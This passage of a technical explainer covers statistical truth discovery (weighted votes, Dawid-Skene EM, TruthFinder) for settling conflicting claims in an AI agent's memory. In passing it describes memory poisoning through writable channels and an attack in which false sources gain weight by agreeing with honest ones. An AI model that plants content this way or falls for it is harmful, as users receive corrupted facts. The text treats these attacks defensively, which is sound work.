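# Jointly estimating source reliability and truth in an AI agent's accumulated memory

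## What is the problem when an agent's memory holds conflicting claims?

Truth discovery is a family of statistical methods that take conflicting reports about the same facts and jointly estimate which reports are true and how reliable each source is. Statisticians and database researchers developed these methods for clinical records, crowdsourced labels and web data. AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as search and email, and keeps a memory between sessions. That memory accumulates statements from many sources, usually with nothing to mark which ones are true.

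Suppose such an assistant keeps a sales manager's diary, and the manager asks for the date of next month's meeting with a supplier. The assistant's memory holds three answers: 12 May from the calendar tool, 13 May from a colleague's email, and 14 May from the supplier's web page. There is only one meeting, so at least two of these dates are wrong.

The date of the meeting is an *item*, a single question of fact on which sources may disagree. Each of the three answers is a *claim*, meaning one source's answer to one item. A *source* is whoever or whatever makes the claim, here the secretary who typed the calendar entry, the colleague who wrote the email, and the supplier. A *channel* is the route by which a claim reaches the agent, here the calendar tool, the inbox or web search. Confusing sources with channels is easy and causes errors, because one channel can carry claims from many sources.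 The inbox brings mail from the colleague, the supplier and strangers, and a single score for "email" would average over all of them. *Reliability* is the probability that a source's claim is true, either in general or on one kind of item, since the colleague may be good on dates but very unreliable on prices.

### What memory systems do with a conflict

A simple rule is to keep the newest value. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial service that files each stored fact under a topic key. A newer fact with the same key replaces the older one in recall, but the older one stays in the history. This works well when facts change and the latest statement is honest. *TEPA* (2026), which presents a method for withdrawing stale memories, reports that on a benchmark of plain fact updates, a store holding only the last value answered 89% of questions correctly, against 58% for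 a store that appended everything.

The rule assumes that a later claim is an update. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with long simulated chat histories. In some, the user's circumstances had changed, for example because they had moved to another city. In others, a later session contained a false statement about something that cannot change, such as the user's birthplace. LangMem, an open-source memory toolkit, did best of six systems on the real changes, answering 50% of questions correctly, but tied for worst on the false statements, with 19%. No system scored above 44% on the false statements.

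*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that settles conflicts offline. In one case, the store held the true claim that the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin* and a later, false claim that he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon he had nothing to do with. The system archived the true claim and kept the false one active. The paper presents this as the desired result because the benchmark tests whether a system adopts the newer statement. That is reasonable for a test of updating, but an agent that reads web pages can't safely favor newer claims by default.

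Another approach keeps every value and chooses among them when the agent answers a question. Mem0, a company that sells a memory layer for agents, switched to this design in April 2026. In its earlier system, a model compared new facts with stored ones and updated or deleted the stored ones. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that this overwriting sometimes erased key information. The new system only adds facts, and it scored much higher than the old one on two standard memory benchmarks. On a third, BEAM, with histories of a million tokens, its lowest score among the ten categories was 35.7, for contradiction resolution.

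An agent that stores every claim can still fail at retrieval, before the model has weighed the conflicting claims. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a user who reports a personal best of 27:12 over five kilometres and months later mentions in passing having run 25:50. When the user asks for their personal best, a system that retrieves by similarity typically returns 27:12, because the older sentence is more similar to the question.

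An agent can also fail when both claims are in front of the model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and places, each table attributed to a source. The models tended to favor a government agency's table over a social media user's. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two agreeing users were instead named above a single table, the models still favored the government's. Repeated text moved them far more than an additional source did. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so the effect may not be the same size in current models.

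Merging is the remaining common approach. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes a consolidation step that checks new memories against existing ones and then adds, updates or removes entries. This keeps the store small, but merging may lose information such as details, order in time and conditions, according to the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026). For example, if a user drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, a merged note that the user "likes coffee and milk" leaves out when the user drinks each, so the agent can't use it to decide which to order in the morning. When Tao and colleagues tested preferences of this kind, LangMem, which consolidates memories, recovered the right condition 16% of the time, compared with 84% for the best system.

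Repeated merging can do more damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite its notes after each of 19 puzzles that it had solved without any memory, and gave it the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. Notes written in one pass over the whole set did not cause this drop. The notes held lessons about solving puzzles, so the result applies to factual claims only by analogy, but repeated lossy rewriting is a bad way to store either.

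Merging two claims into one sentence also makes it harder to judge sources, because the agent can no longer tell who claimed what. Memory systems vary widely in how much of a conflict they preserve. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* that the complete conflict was still visible in 91.7% of cases with Letta and 46.2% with MemOS.

Some designs leave the conflict unresolved instead. *Memanto* (2026) describes a store that notifies the agent of a contradiction and offers to replace the old memory, retain it, or keep both with a flag for human review. Qin and Lu mark an entry as contested until later evidence settles it, and they keep displaced values so that a mistaken update can be undone. This is an improvement because it preserves the evidence, but someone still has to decide which claim to believe, and a flag gives no basis for deciding.

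Some contradictions arise without any source being wrong. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates facts that have changed, stored facts that were mistaken, and statements that each hold in their own context. Estimating source reliability helps mainly with mistakes. An agent can resolve the other two kinds by stating the item more narrowly, for example as the user's best time as of June or the user's drink at breakfast. If two claims still disagree about the narrower item, they cannot both be true.

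### Counting votes and weighing them

The obvious way to settle such a disagreement is to take the most frequent answer, but this majority vote can go wrong because it treats all sources as equally reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest. The most frequent answer was 29,035 feet, while Wikipedia had 29,029, which the survey takes as the truth.

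A weighted vote counts each source according to its reliability. Suppose the manager asks whether the meeting takes place at the supplier's office. The secretary, whose reliability is 0.9, has entered yes. The entries from the colleague and the supplier's web page, which each have reliability 0.6, are no. A majority vote gives no, by two to one, but this pattern of answers is more probable if the truth is yes. In that case the secretary is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The ratio is four to one, so if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes now has probability 0.8.

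The same sum in terms of odds shows where the weights come from. A source with reliability *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). That is 9 for the secretary and 1.5 for each of the others, whose joint contribution is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The odds are therefore 9 to 2.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the procedure becomes an ordinary vote in which each source has the weight

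*w* = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

With natural logarithms, the secretary's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so six sources of reliability 0.6 would be needed to outvote the secretary. A source that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a yes from it counts as evidence for no.

This assumes that the sources err independently and that each is as reliable when the truth is yes as when it is no. If the colleague had copied the web page, the two would count as one source, and the probability of yes would rise to 0.86.

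With more than two possible answers, the rule also needs an assumption about how likely a mistaken source is to give each wrong answer. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely. Under that assumption, with the same reliabilities and three possible days for the meeting, the secretary's date of 12 May has a probability of 0.75, and the colleague's and supplier's dates have 0.125 each.

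Accounting for how each source errs can give more accurate answers than majority voting. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated 480 people, each described by five records that distort the truth in different ways: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an activity log and a device log. Majority voting answered about 69% of questions correctly. Using only the best record for each kind of question raised this to 77.3%, because several biased records could no longer outvote an accurate one. A method that had learned how each record tends to err reached 80.3%. The best language model, answering directly from all five records, got 70.0%. Giving GPT-5.4 a written description of each record's bias raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

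However, the gain depends on having the right weights. Singh compared a probabilistic update with keeping the newest value on short synthetic sequences of conflicting observations. When every observation carried the same reliability, the probabilistic update scored 67.1 and keeping the newest value scored 73.5. When the observations carried their true reliabilities, the same update scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the newest value. Likewise, in the meeting example, the probability of yes drops from 0.8 to 0.51 if the secretary's reliability is really 0.7.

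An agent seldom has the data it would need to work out a figure like the 0.9. In the experiment with the simulated people, the learned method had practised, in each run, on 216 of them whose true behaviour it could look up. An agent could count how often the secretary had been right if it knew the true dates of many past meetings, and it could estimate the dates if it knew how reliable the secretary was. Usually it knows neither, and it needs each to estimate the other.

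Li and colleagues illustrate this with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. One source has all six right, another three, and the last only one. A reader who knew this would reject the two poorer sources' claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but a reader who doesn't know the answers sees two votes for Kenya and one for Hawaii. Truth discovery tries to estimate reliability and truth together from the whole table, on the principle that sources which often supply true claims should be rated as reliable, and claims from reliable sources are probably true. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979.

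### Three things that "trust" can mean

"Trust" can refer to at least three different properties, and a source can have any of them without the others. Describing the result as a measure of how far the agent should trust each source is therefore ambiguous.

Reliability about facts was defined above. The security of a channel depends on who can write to it. A public wiki page may have been accurate for years and still be insecure because anyone can edit it, whereas a calendar that only the secretary can change is secure even if the secretary is careless. Authority is a source's right to instruct the agent. The manager has that right even if they often misremember meeting dates, but a weather service has no right to tell the assistant to cancel a flight, even if its forecasts have never been wrong.

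Truth discovery estimates only reliability. Its input is a table of who claimed what, which does not record who holds the password to a channel or whose orders the agent should follow. Agreement between sources can suggest that a web page has been right so far, but it cannot show that the same author will write the page's next claim. A different author could use the page to plant false or harmful content in the agent's memory, an attack called memory poisoning. Singh therefore separates channel security from claim reliability and assigns each channel's trust level by hand. Whoever deploys the agent must likewise decide which sources may give it instructions, however accurate a source has been.

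## How can reliability be estimated when nobody knows the truth?

Two clinicians who take the same patient's history often record different answers, and usually nobody can check who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a model that estimates each clinician's error rates from such records without the true answers. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reworks the 1979 data, in which anaesthetists rated 45 patients. Each patient was an item, each anaesthetist a source, and each rating a claim.

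The model later became a standard tool for crowdsourcing, where a company pays many strangers to label images or texts and has to decide whose labels to believe. *Truth Discovery and Crowdsourcing Aggregation*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, treats crowdsourcing and truth discovery as one problem, but notes that a company buying labels can fix the possible answers in advance. This difference matters for agents, which have to take claims in whatever form they arrive.

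### How the model describes a source

The Dawid-Skene model describes each source by a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of every answer for every possible truth. Suppose the sales manager's colleague tends to assume that clients will turn up. When the question is whether a client has confirmed a meeting, the colleague's matrix might look like this:

| Truth | Colleague answers yes | Colleague answers no |
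|---|---|---|
| Client has confirmed | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Client has not confirmed | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A "no" from this colleague is much better evidence than a "yes". A "no" raises the odds against confirmation by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05), because the colleague almost never says no about a client who has confirmed. A "yes" raises the odds of confirmation by a factor of 2.4 (0.95/0.40). If clients confirm half the time, the colleague is right 77.5% of the time, and a weighted vote based on that figure would use a factor of 3.4 for both answers.

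With *K* possible answers, a matrix has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers, so four answers require twelve per source. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that a model this flexible often overfits small data sets. The simplest alternative has one parameter per source, and crowdsourcing researchers call it the one-coin model. Source *i* gives the true answer with probability *p*ᵢ, whatever the truth is, and gives each of the *K* − 1 wrong answers with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*K* − 1). Singh's calculation for the three possible meeting days used the same assumption.

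An agent will often have to use the one-parameter version, because a confusion matrix makes sense only if the same answers recur from item to item, as "yes" and "no" do. The dates of different meetings have no common set of answers, so the agent could not fill in a row for "12 May" over time. Gao and colleagues note that methods based on confusion matrices do not work on claims gathered from open text.

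To fit the model, let πₖ be the share of items whose true answer is *k*, let θᵢ(*k*, *l*) be the probability that source *i* answers *l* when the truth is *k*, and let *y*ᵢₜ be the answer that source *i* gave on item *t*. The probability of the whole table of claims, called the likelihood, is

L = ∏ₜ [ Σₖ πₖ ∏ᵢ θᵢ(*k*, *y*ᵢₜ) ].

The inner product multiplies the probabilities of the sources' answers about one item, given one supposed truth *k*. The sum covers every possible truth because nobody knows which one holds, and the outer product combines the items. Dawid and Skene's estimates are the values of π and θ that maximize L.

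Because of the sum, no formula gives the maximum directly. If the true answers were known, only one term would remain for each item, and the best estimates would be simple counts, such as how often the colleague answered yes about clients who had not confirmed.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, gets around this by alternating between two easier problems. The expectation step treats the current reliabilities as correct and calculates the probability of each answer to each item:

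*q*ₜ(*k*) is proportional to πₖ ∏ᵢ θᵢ(*k*, *y*ᵢₜ).

This is the weighted vote again, expressed as a probability. The maximisation step then counts answers as if the truth were known, but splits each item among the possible true answers according to these probabilities. An item whose true answer is 0 with probability 0.76 counts as 0.76 of an item whose truth is 0 and 0.24 of an item whose truth is 1. The new θᵢ(*k*, *l*) is the sum of *q*ₜ(*k*) over the items on which source *i* answered *l*, divided by the sum of *q*ₜ(*k*) over all the items that source *i* answered. In the one-parameter version, a source's new reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave.

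A small case shows the arithmetic. Three sources answer five yes/no items, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure usually starts by treating the majority answers as true. A then has four right and one wrong, B five right and none wrong, and C three right and two wrong. Adding one to each source's counts of right and wrong answers gives a reliability of 5/7 = 0.71 for A, 6/7 = 0.86 for B and 4/7 = 0.57 for C.

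The added counts keep the method from treating a source as infallible because of a short perfect record. Without them, B would have reliability 1 and infinite weight. Every later estimate of the truth would then match B's answers, so B's score would stay perfect. Pullin and colleagues use a stronger version by default, equivalent to about eight earlier answers of which 60% were right. With only five items, that assumption would affect the reliability estimate more than the data would.

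The expectation step comes next, and it treats 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. B's reliability is worth a factor of 6, A's 2.5 and C's 1.33. On item 5, B and C answer 0 and A answers 1, so the odds for 0 are 6 × 1.33 / 2.5 = 3.2, and the belief in 0 is 0.76. The belief in 1 is 0.95 on items 1 and 4, where all three agree, and 0.92 on items 2 and 3, where C disagrees.

The maximisation step recounts each source's right answers using these fractions. A answered 1 on every item, so its expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.24 = 3.98, and its reliability is 4.98/7 = 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.79 for B and 0.55 for C. B drops the most because its perfect record depended on treating item 5 as settled.

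The procedure repeats these steps until the numbers stop moving:

| | A | B | C | Belief in "0" on item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from majority | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Second pass | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Third pass | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Fourth pass | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C's estimated accuracy ends up at chance, so its vote has no weight, and the votes of A and B cancel out on item 5. The first pass produced a fairly confident answer for that item, but most of the confidence came from assuming that the majority was right. Five items do not contain enough information to determine the answer.

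A single reliability estimate per source can also miss a bias toward one answer. In the example, A answered 1 every time, as would a source that says yes to everything. If we estimate a separate error rate for each true value, using the same majority start and added counts, A's estimated probability of answering 1 is 5/6 when the truth is 1 and 2/3 when it is 0. A's "1" then multiplies the odds that the truth is 1 by only 1.25, compared with 2.5 in the one-parameter version.

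Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". Each pass raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. But the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one if it starts in the wrong place, as *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points out.

### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

A short calculation shows that a table of claims contains information about the sources' accuracy. The calculation is needed because EM starts from the majority and might just be returning the majority's opinion in a more complicated form.

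Take two sources that answer yes/no items and err independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ). They disagree when exactly one is right, which has probability *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ⱼ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

agreement − disagreement = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1).

We can measure the left side without knowing the truth, by counting how often two sources agree. The right side contains only the two accuracies. We define *s*ᵢ as 2*p*ᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that guesses. One pair isn't enough, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Two sources that agree 74% of the time might be right 90% and 80% of the time, or one might be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. Three sources form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

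For example, let the reliabilities be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the values of *s* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The three pairs then have agreement minus disagreement of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who saw only these pair values could multiply the two that involve the first source and divide by the one that does not:

*s*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The square root is 0.8, so the first source's reliability is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The same operation gives 0.36 and 0.16 for the other two squares, so those sources' reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7.

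*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) turns this formula into an estimation method that needs no iteration. For each source, it uses the pair of other sources with the strongest measured relationship. The method keeps only two running totals for each pair of sources, the number of items both have answered and the number of agreements minus disagreements. An agent could therefore update its estimates as claims arrive, without going back through its whole memory.

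The calculation extends to items with *K* > 2 possible answers. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) defines a source's skill as *s*ᵢ = (*Kp*ᵢ − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *p*ᵢ is its probability of being correct, so skill is again 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. In the one-parameter model, if two sources agree on a fraction *a* of items, then (*Ka* − 1)/(*K* − 1) equals the product of their skills in expectation. Because this holds for every pair, skills can be estimated even when some pairs have no items in common. Once the skills of three overlapping sources have been estimated, a fourth source needs to overlap with only one of them, provided that one's skill is not 0.

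### What the calculation requires

The derivation multiplied *p*ᵢ by *p*ⱼ, which is valid only if the sources' errors are independent given the truth. Otherwise, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the secretary is 0.9 reliable, and the colleague is 0.6 reliable and copies everything from a web page that is also 0.6 reliable. The colleague and the page always agree, so the formula gives both of them a reliability of 1 and lowers the secretary's to 0.58. Sources can also coordinate on purpose. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack in which false sources earn weight by agreeing with honest ones on other items.

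Even when no source copies another, sources will tend to make errors on the same items if some items are harder than others. Suppose three sources are each right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their true average reliability is 0.75. The pair values average (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, from which the formula gives 0.82. This estimate is too high because the sources' agreement on the easy items dominates the average.

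*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) models properties of the items as well as the sources, including how difficult each item is and how easy its answer is to guess. *AGORA* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that judge which of two texts is better. Leaving ties aside, judge *i* prefers text *a* to text *b* with a probability that depends on γᵢ(*s*ₐ − *s*_b), where γᵢ is how well the judge tells better texts from worse ones and *s* is a text's quality. When two texts are almost equally good, every judge is close to guessing, so an error there doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is poor. Such models fit real sources better, but they have to estimate more quantities from the same claims.

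#### The mirror solution

Yes/no items also have an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. Every estimate has a mirror image, in which each true answer is reversed and each reliability *p* becomes 1 − *p*, and the observed claims have the same probability under both. For example, sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 agree and disagree as often as sources with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because both factors in (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1) change sign and the product stays the same. In the five-item example, the mirror image has answers 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and sources that are mostly wrong, but it fits the claims equally well.

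Choosing between the two requires something from outside the table. Bonald and Combes prove that reliabilities can be recovered if at least three sources are better or worse than guessing and the sum of all the *s*ᵢ is positive. The second condition means that the sources are better than chance on average, which rules out the mirror image but still allows individual sources to be worse than chance. For example, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, and the third source rightly gets a negative weight.

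Starting EM from the majority vote implicitly assumes that sources are mostly right. If the sources are better than chance on balance, the majority answers are usually closer to the truth than to its opposite, and EM converges to the nearer likelihood peak. Zhang and colleagues make the assumption explicit by flipping all the initial reliability estimates if their average is below chance. Because both methods assume that sources are mostly right, their results cannot show that it is true.

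*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) takes the same step with language-model judges. It fits the Dawid-Skene model to yes/no verdicts from panels of judges and, without using correct labels, picks the orientation that agrees better with majority votes. It then uses the uncertainty of each estimated answer to predict which answers are wrong. Reversing the orientation flips every answer but leaves this uncertainty unchanged, so the uncertainty can't reveal that the wrong orientation was picked. A few verified items, whose true answers the agent has learned independently of the sources, would usually reveal the error.

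The problem is larger when there are more than two possible answers and each source has a full confusion matrix, because any relabelling of the true answers fits the data equally well if the matrices change to match. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by assuming that, on average within each of three groups of sources, the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

#### Enough items in common

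The pair values in the example were exact, but an agent would have to estimate them from counts. With 50 shared items, the estimate for the third pair, whose true value is 0.24, has a standard error of about 0.14. If that estimate were one standard error too low and the other two were exact, the first source's estimated reliability would be 1.11, which is impossible. With 1,000 shared items, the standard error is 0.03, and an estimate one standard error too low would give a reliability of about 0.93 instead of the true 0.9.

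In the five-item example, the formula fails. A and B agree four times and disagree once, which gives a pair value of 0.6. The value is 0.2 for B and C, and −0.2 for A and C. No set of reliabilities can produce these three values, because their product should equal a square, which can't be negative, and here it is negative. EM still returned an answer, and the only sign of how weakly it was supported was that item 5 drifted towards 0.5.

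Bonald and Combes work out how many items are enough to estimate the sizes of the *s*ᵢ. The number is proportional to 1/(α²*a*⁴ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor, where α is the fraction of items that each source answers, ε is the largest acceptable error in any *s*ᵢ, and *a*² is the product of the second- and third-largest *s*ᵢ, ignoring signs. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

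The method needs more items when sources overlap little, and two sources that each answer a tenth of the items share only a hundredth of them. Weak sources increase the number even more. If the second- and third-best sources have reliability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the sufficient number of items is 256 times larger. One excellent source does not remove this problem, because the method can identify it only by comparing it with at least two other informative sources. Choosing between the mirror images also takes more items when the sources are, on average, only slightly better than chance.

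For sources with few claims, Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the model, in which every source's confusion matrix is drawn from a common distribution. The estimate for a source starts close to the group average and moves toward the source's own record as its claims accumulate. This makes the estimates for a new source more stable, but it also treats the source as about as reliable as the group before there is evidence that it is.

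### Guarantees and test results

From a general result on voting rules, Li and Yu derive a bound for plain majority voting. For yes/no items that all *M* sources answer, the expected error rate of a majority vote is at most

exp( −2*M*(*p̄* − ½)² ),

where *p̄* is the sources' average reliability and exceeds one half. For 50 sources with an average reliability of 0.75, that is about 0.2%. As the number of sources grows, the error rate tends to zero if their average reliability stays above chance, and it tends to 100% if the average stays below. Adding sources therefore helps or harms depending on the same assumption that selects between the mirror images. The result also requires independent errors, so fifty copies of one web page would not qualify.

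Their method, iterative weighted majority voting, is similar to EM but simpler. It starts with the majority answers, calculates the fraction *p* of each source's answers that match them, and gives the source the weight 2*p* − 1. It then votes again with these weights and repeats the process. The weight approximates the log-odds weight for sources near chance, but it cannot exceed 1, so a source that happens to match every answer so far cannot overrule all the others indefinitely. In simulations, the method was as accurate as EM and much faster.

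Li and Yu's guarantee covers only a single round of reweighting, under the one-parameter model, with yes/no items that every source answers. The average reliability must also be at least

½ + 1/*M* + √( (*M* − 1) ln 2 / (2*M*²) ).

For 10 sources, this comes to 0.78, and for 5 sources it is 0.94. With four or fewer it exceeds 1, so the theorem does not apply to the three sources in the meeting example. Even where the theorem applies, its bound can be very loose. For 10 sources of reliability 0.85 and 1,000 items, it bounds the error rate at 76%, although a plain majority vote would be wrong on less than 1% of items. The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound changes with more data. The bound improves as items accumulate, but adding sources improves it only until their number reaches about the square root of the number of items. Beyond that, there are too many reliabilities to estimate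 from the number of answers each source gives.

Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result by giving EM a better start. In the one-parameter model, they first estimate every reliability from pairwise agreement, much as in the calculation above, then flip the estimates if their average is below chance, and finally run at least one pass of EM. With enough sources and items, this recovers the true answer to every item with high probability. If δ is the permitted chance of failure, *m* the number of sources and *n* the number of items, each reliability is then correct to within

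2√( 3 log(6*m*/δ) / *n* ).

For ten sources and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 0.29 with 1,000 items and 0.09 with 10,000.

The theorem assumes independent errors, an average reliability above chance, and no source that is perfect or always wrong. The stated version also assumes that every source answers every item. The required number of items grows with the inverse sixth power of the third-best source's distance from chance. The conditions are much harsher for full confusion matrices, where the number of items in the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of possible answers and rises steeply when the sources have trouble telling some answers apart.

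More items cannot make up for too few sources. Zhang and colleagues also prove that below a certain number of sources, any method will get a fixed fraction of items wrong. For sources of reliability 0.55 that answer everything, the threshold is about 12. The meeting example has the same limit in a milder form. Even if an agent knew that its three sources had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the best possible vote would still be wrong on 9.8% of yes/no items, hardly better than the 10% error rate from trusting the first source alone. With exact reliabilities, the agent can work out how uncertain each answer is, but it cannot remove that uncertainty.

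The methods work better in practice than one would expect from the theorems. Zhang and colleagues compared them on five crowdsourced data sets with known correct answers. The table gives the percentage of items each method got wrong. The last column shows a version of their method for full confusion matrices, with starting values computed from agreement statistics.

| Data set | Answers per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, majority start | Dawid-Skene, computed start |
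|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

Estimating reliability with EM produced fewer errors than majority voting on every dataset, and less than half as many on the bird dataset. Starting EM from the initialisation with a proven guarantee gave almost the same results as starting it from the majority vote, which suggests that ordinary EM rarely got stuck at a poor solution on these data. A rival method that also has theoretical guarantees was wrong on 52% of the document judgments, much worse than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its idealised assumptions did not hold for real workers.

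Across these data sets, workers answered an average of 49 to 141 items each, and a typical item had at least four or five answers. Error rates were highest for document quality, which had the fewest answers per item and where even the best method was wrong on almost three in ten items. An agent that has seen two claims about most items, from sources it has encountered only a handful of times, has much less evidence than any of these data sets provides.

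## How do TruthFinder and later methods resolve conflicting web data?

Websites give truth discovery methods less usable data than crowdsourcing workers do. Each site covers its own selection of items, and the answers vary too much from item to item to use confusion matrices. *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (2008), by Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, presented TruthFinder, an early method for such data. Later methods mostly keep its iterative loop but change how they weight sources or what they count as an error.

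### TruthFinder

TruthFinder keeps a *trust* for every site and a *confidence* for every value that some site gives. The trust of site *w* is the average confidence of the *n*(*w*) values it gives:

*t*(*w*) = Σ *s*(*v*) / *n*(*w*).

The confidence of a value is the probability that at least one of the sites giving it is right, if they err independently:

*s*(*v*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *t*(*w*)).

Suppose two sites, each with a trust of 0.9, give 12 May as the date of a trade fair. The probability that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the date has a confidence of 0.99. The procedure starts every site at the same trust. It then computes the confidence of each claim, sets each site's trust to the average confidence of its claims, and repeats these two steps until the trusts hardly change.

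Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a site has the weight τ(*w*) = −ln(1 − *t*(*w*)), the score of a value is

σ(*v*) = Σ τ(*w*).

A site with trust 0.9 has a weight of 2.30, and two of them give a score of 4.61, which is again a confidence of 0.99. The weighted vote with log-odds weights also adds up weights, but it gives a site that is right half the time a weight of zero. Here such a site has a weight of 0.69, so seven of them are enough to give any value a confidence of 0.99. Support for one value also doesn't lower the confidence of its rivals. If two more sites with trust 0.9 give 13 May, both dates have a confidence of 0.99, although at most one can be right. A later family of methods called Accu corrects this by making the probabilities of the rival values add up to 1.

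TruthFinder then adjusts the scores for similarity, because one value can lend support to another:

σ\*(*v*) = σ(*v*) + ρ Σ σ(*v*′) · imp(*v*′ → *v*).

The function imp ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when *v*′ being true would make *v* more likely, and negative when the two conflict. The parameter ρ sets the weight of the adjustment. Suppose a third site, with trust 0.8, gives "12 May, 10:00", which has a score of 1.61. If imp is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the score of "12 May" rises by 0.64 to 5.25. Someone has to write the imp function for each kind of data.

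The last step allows for copying between sites, which makes the confidence too high. TruthFinder shrinks every score by a damping factor γ, which Yin, Han and Yu set to 0.3, and converts it to a confidence with

*s*(*v*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γσ\*(*v*))).

With the damping, and without the third site, two sites with a trust of 0.9 produce a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.99. But the damping factor is the same for all sites, whether or not they copy, and it only delays the effect of copying. If similarity is ignored, two sites that agree only with each other settle at a trust of about 0.65, but four sites that always repeat each other climb towards 1, whatever they publish. Preventing this requires copy detection, which the basic method lacks.

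Yin, Han and Yu tested TruthFinder on listings of about 1,260 computing books from nearly 900 online booksellers. They checked the author lists for 100 of the books against the covers. TruthFinder got the full list right for 85 of them, and majority voting did so for 71.

Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* that comparisons of this kind put voting at a disadvantage because they count votes for whole author lists. If two shops list authors *a* and *b*, and three list *a* and *c*, then author *a* has five votes, but a vote over whole lists counts only two for the first list and three for the second. When they cleaned the bookseller data and counted author by author, voting judged 88% of the candidate authors correctly. TruthFinder also scored 88%, because it accepted every author that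 any shop had named.

### Numbers alongside categories

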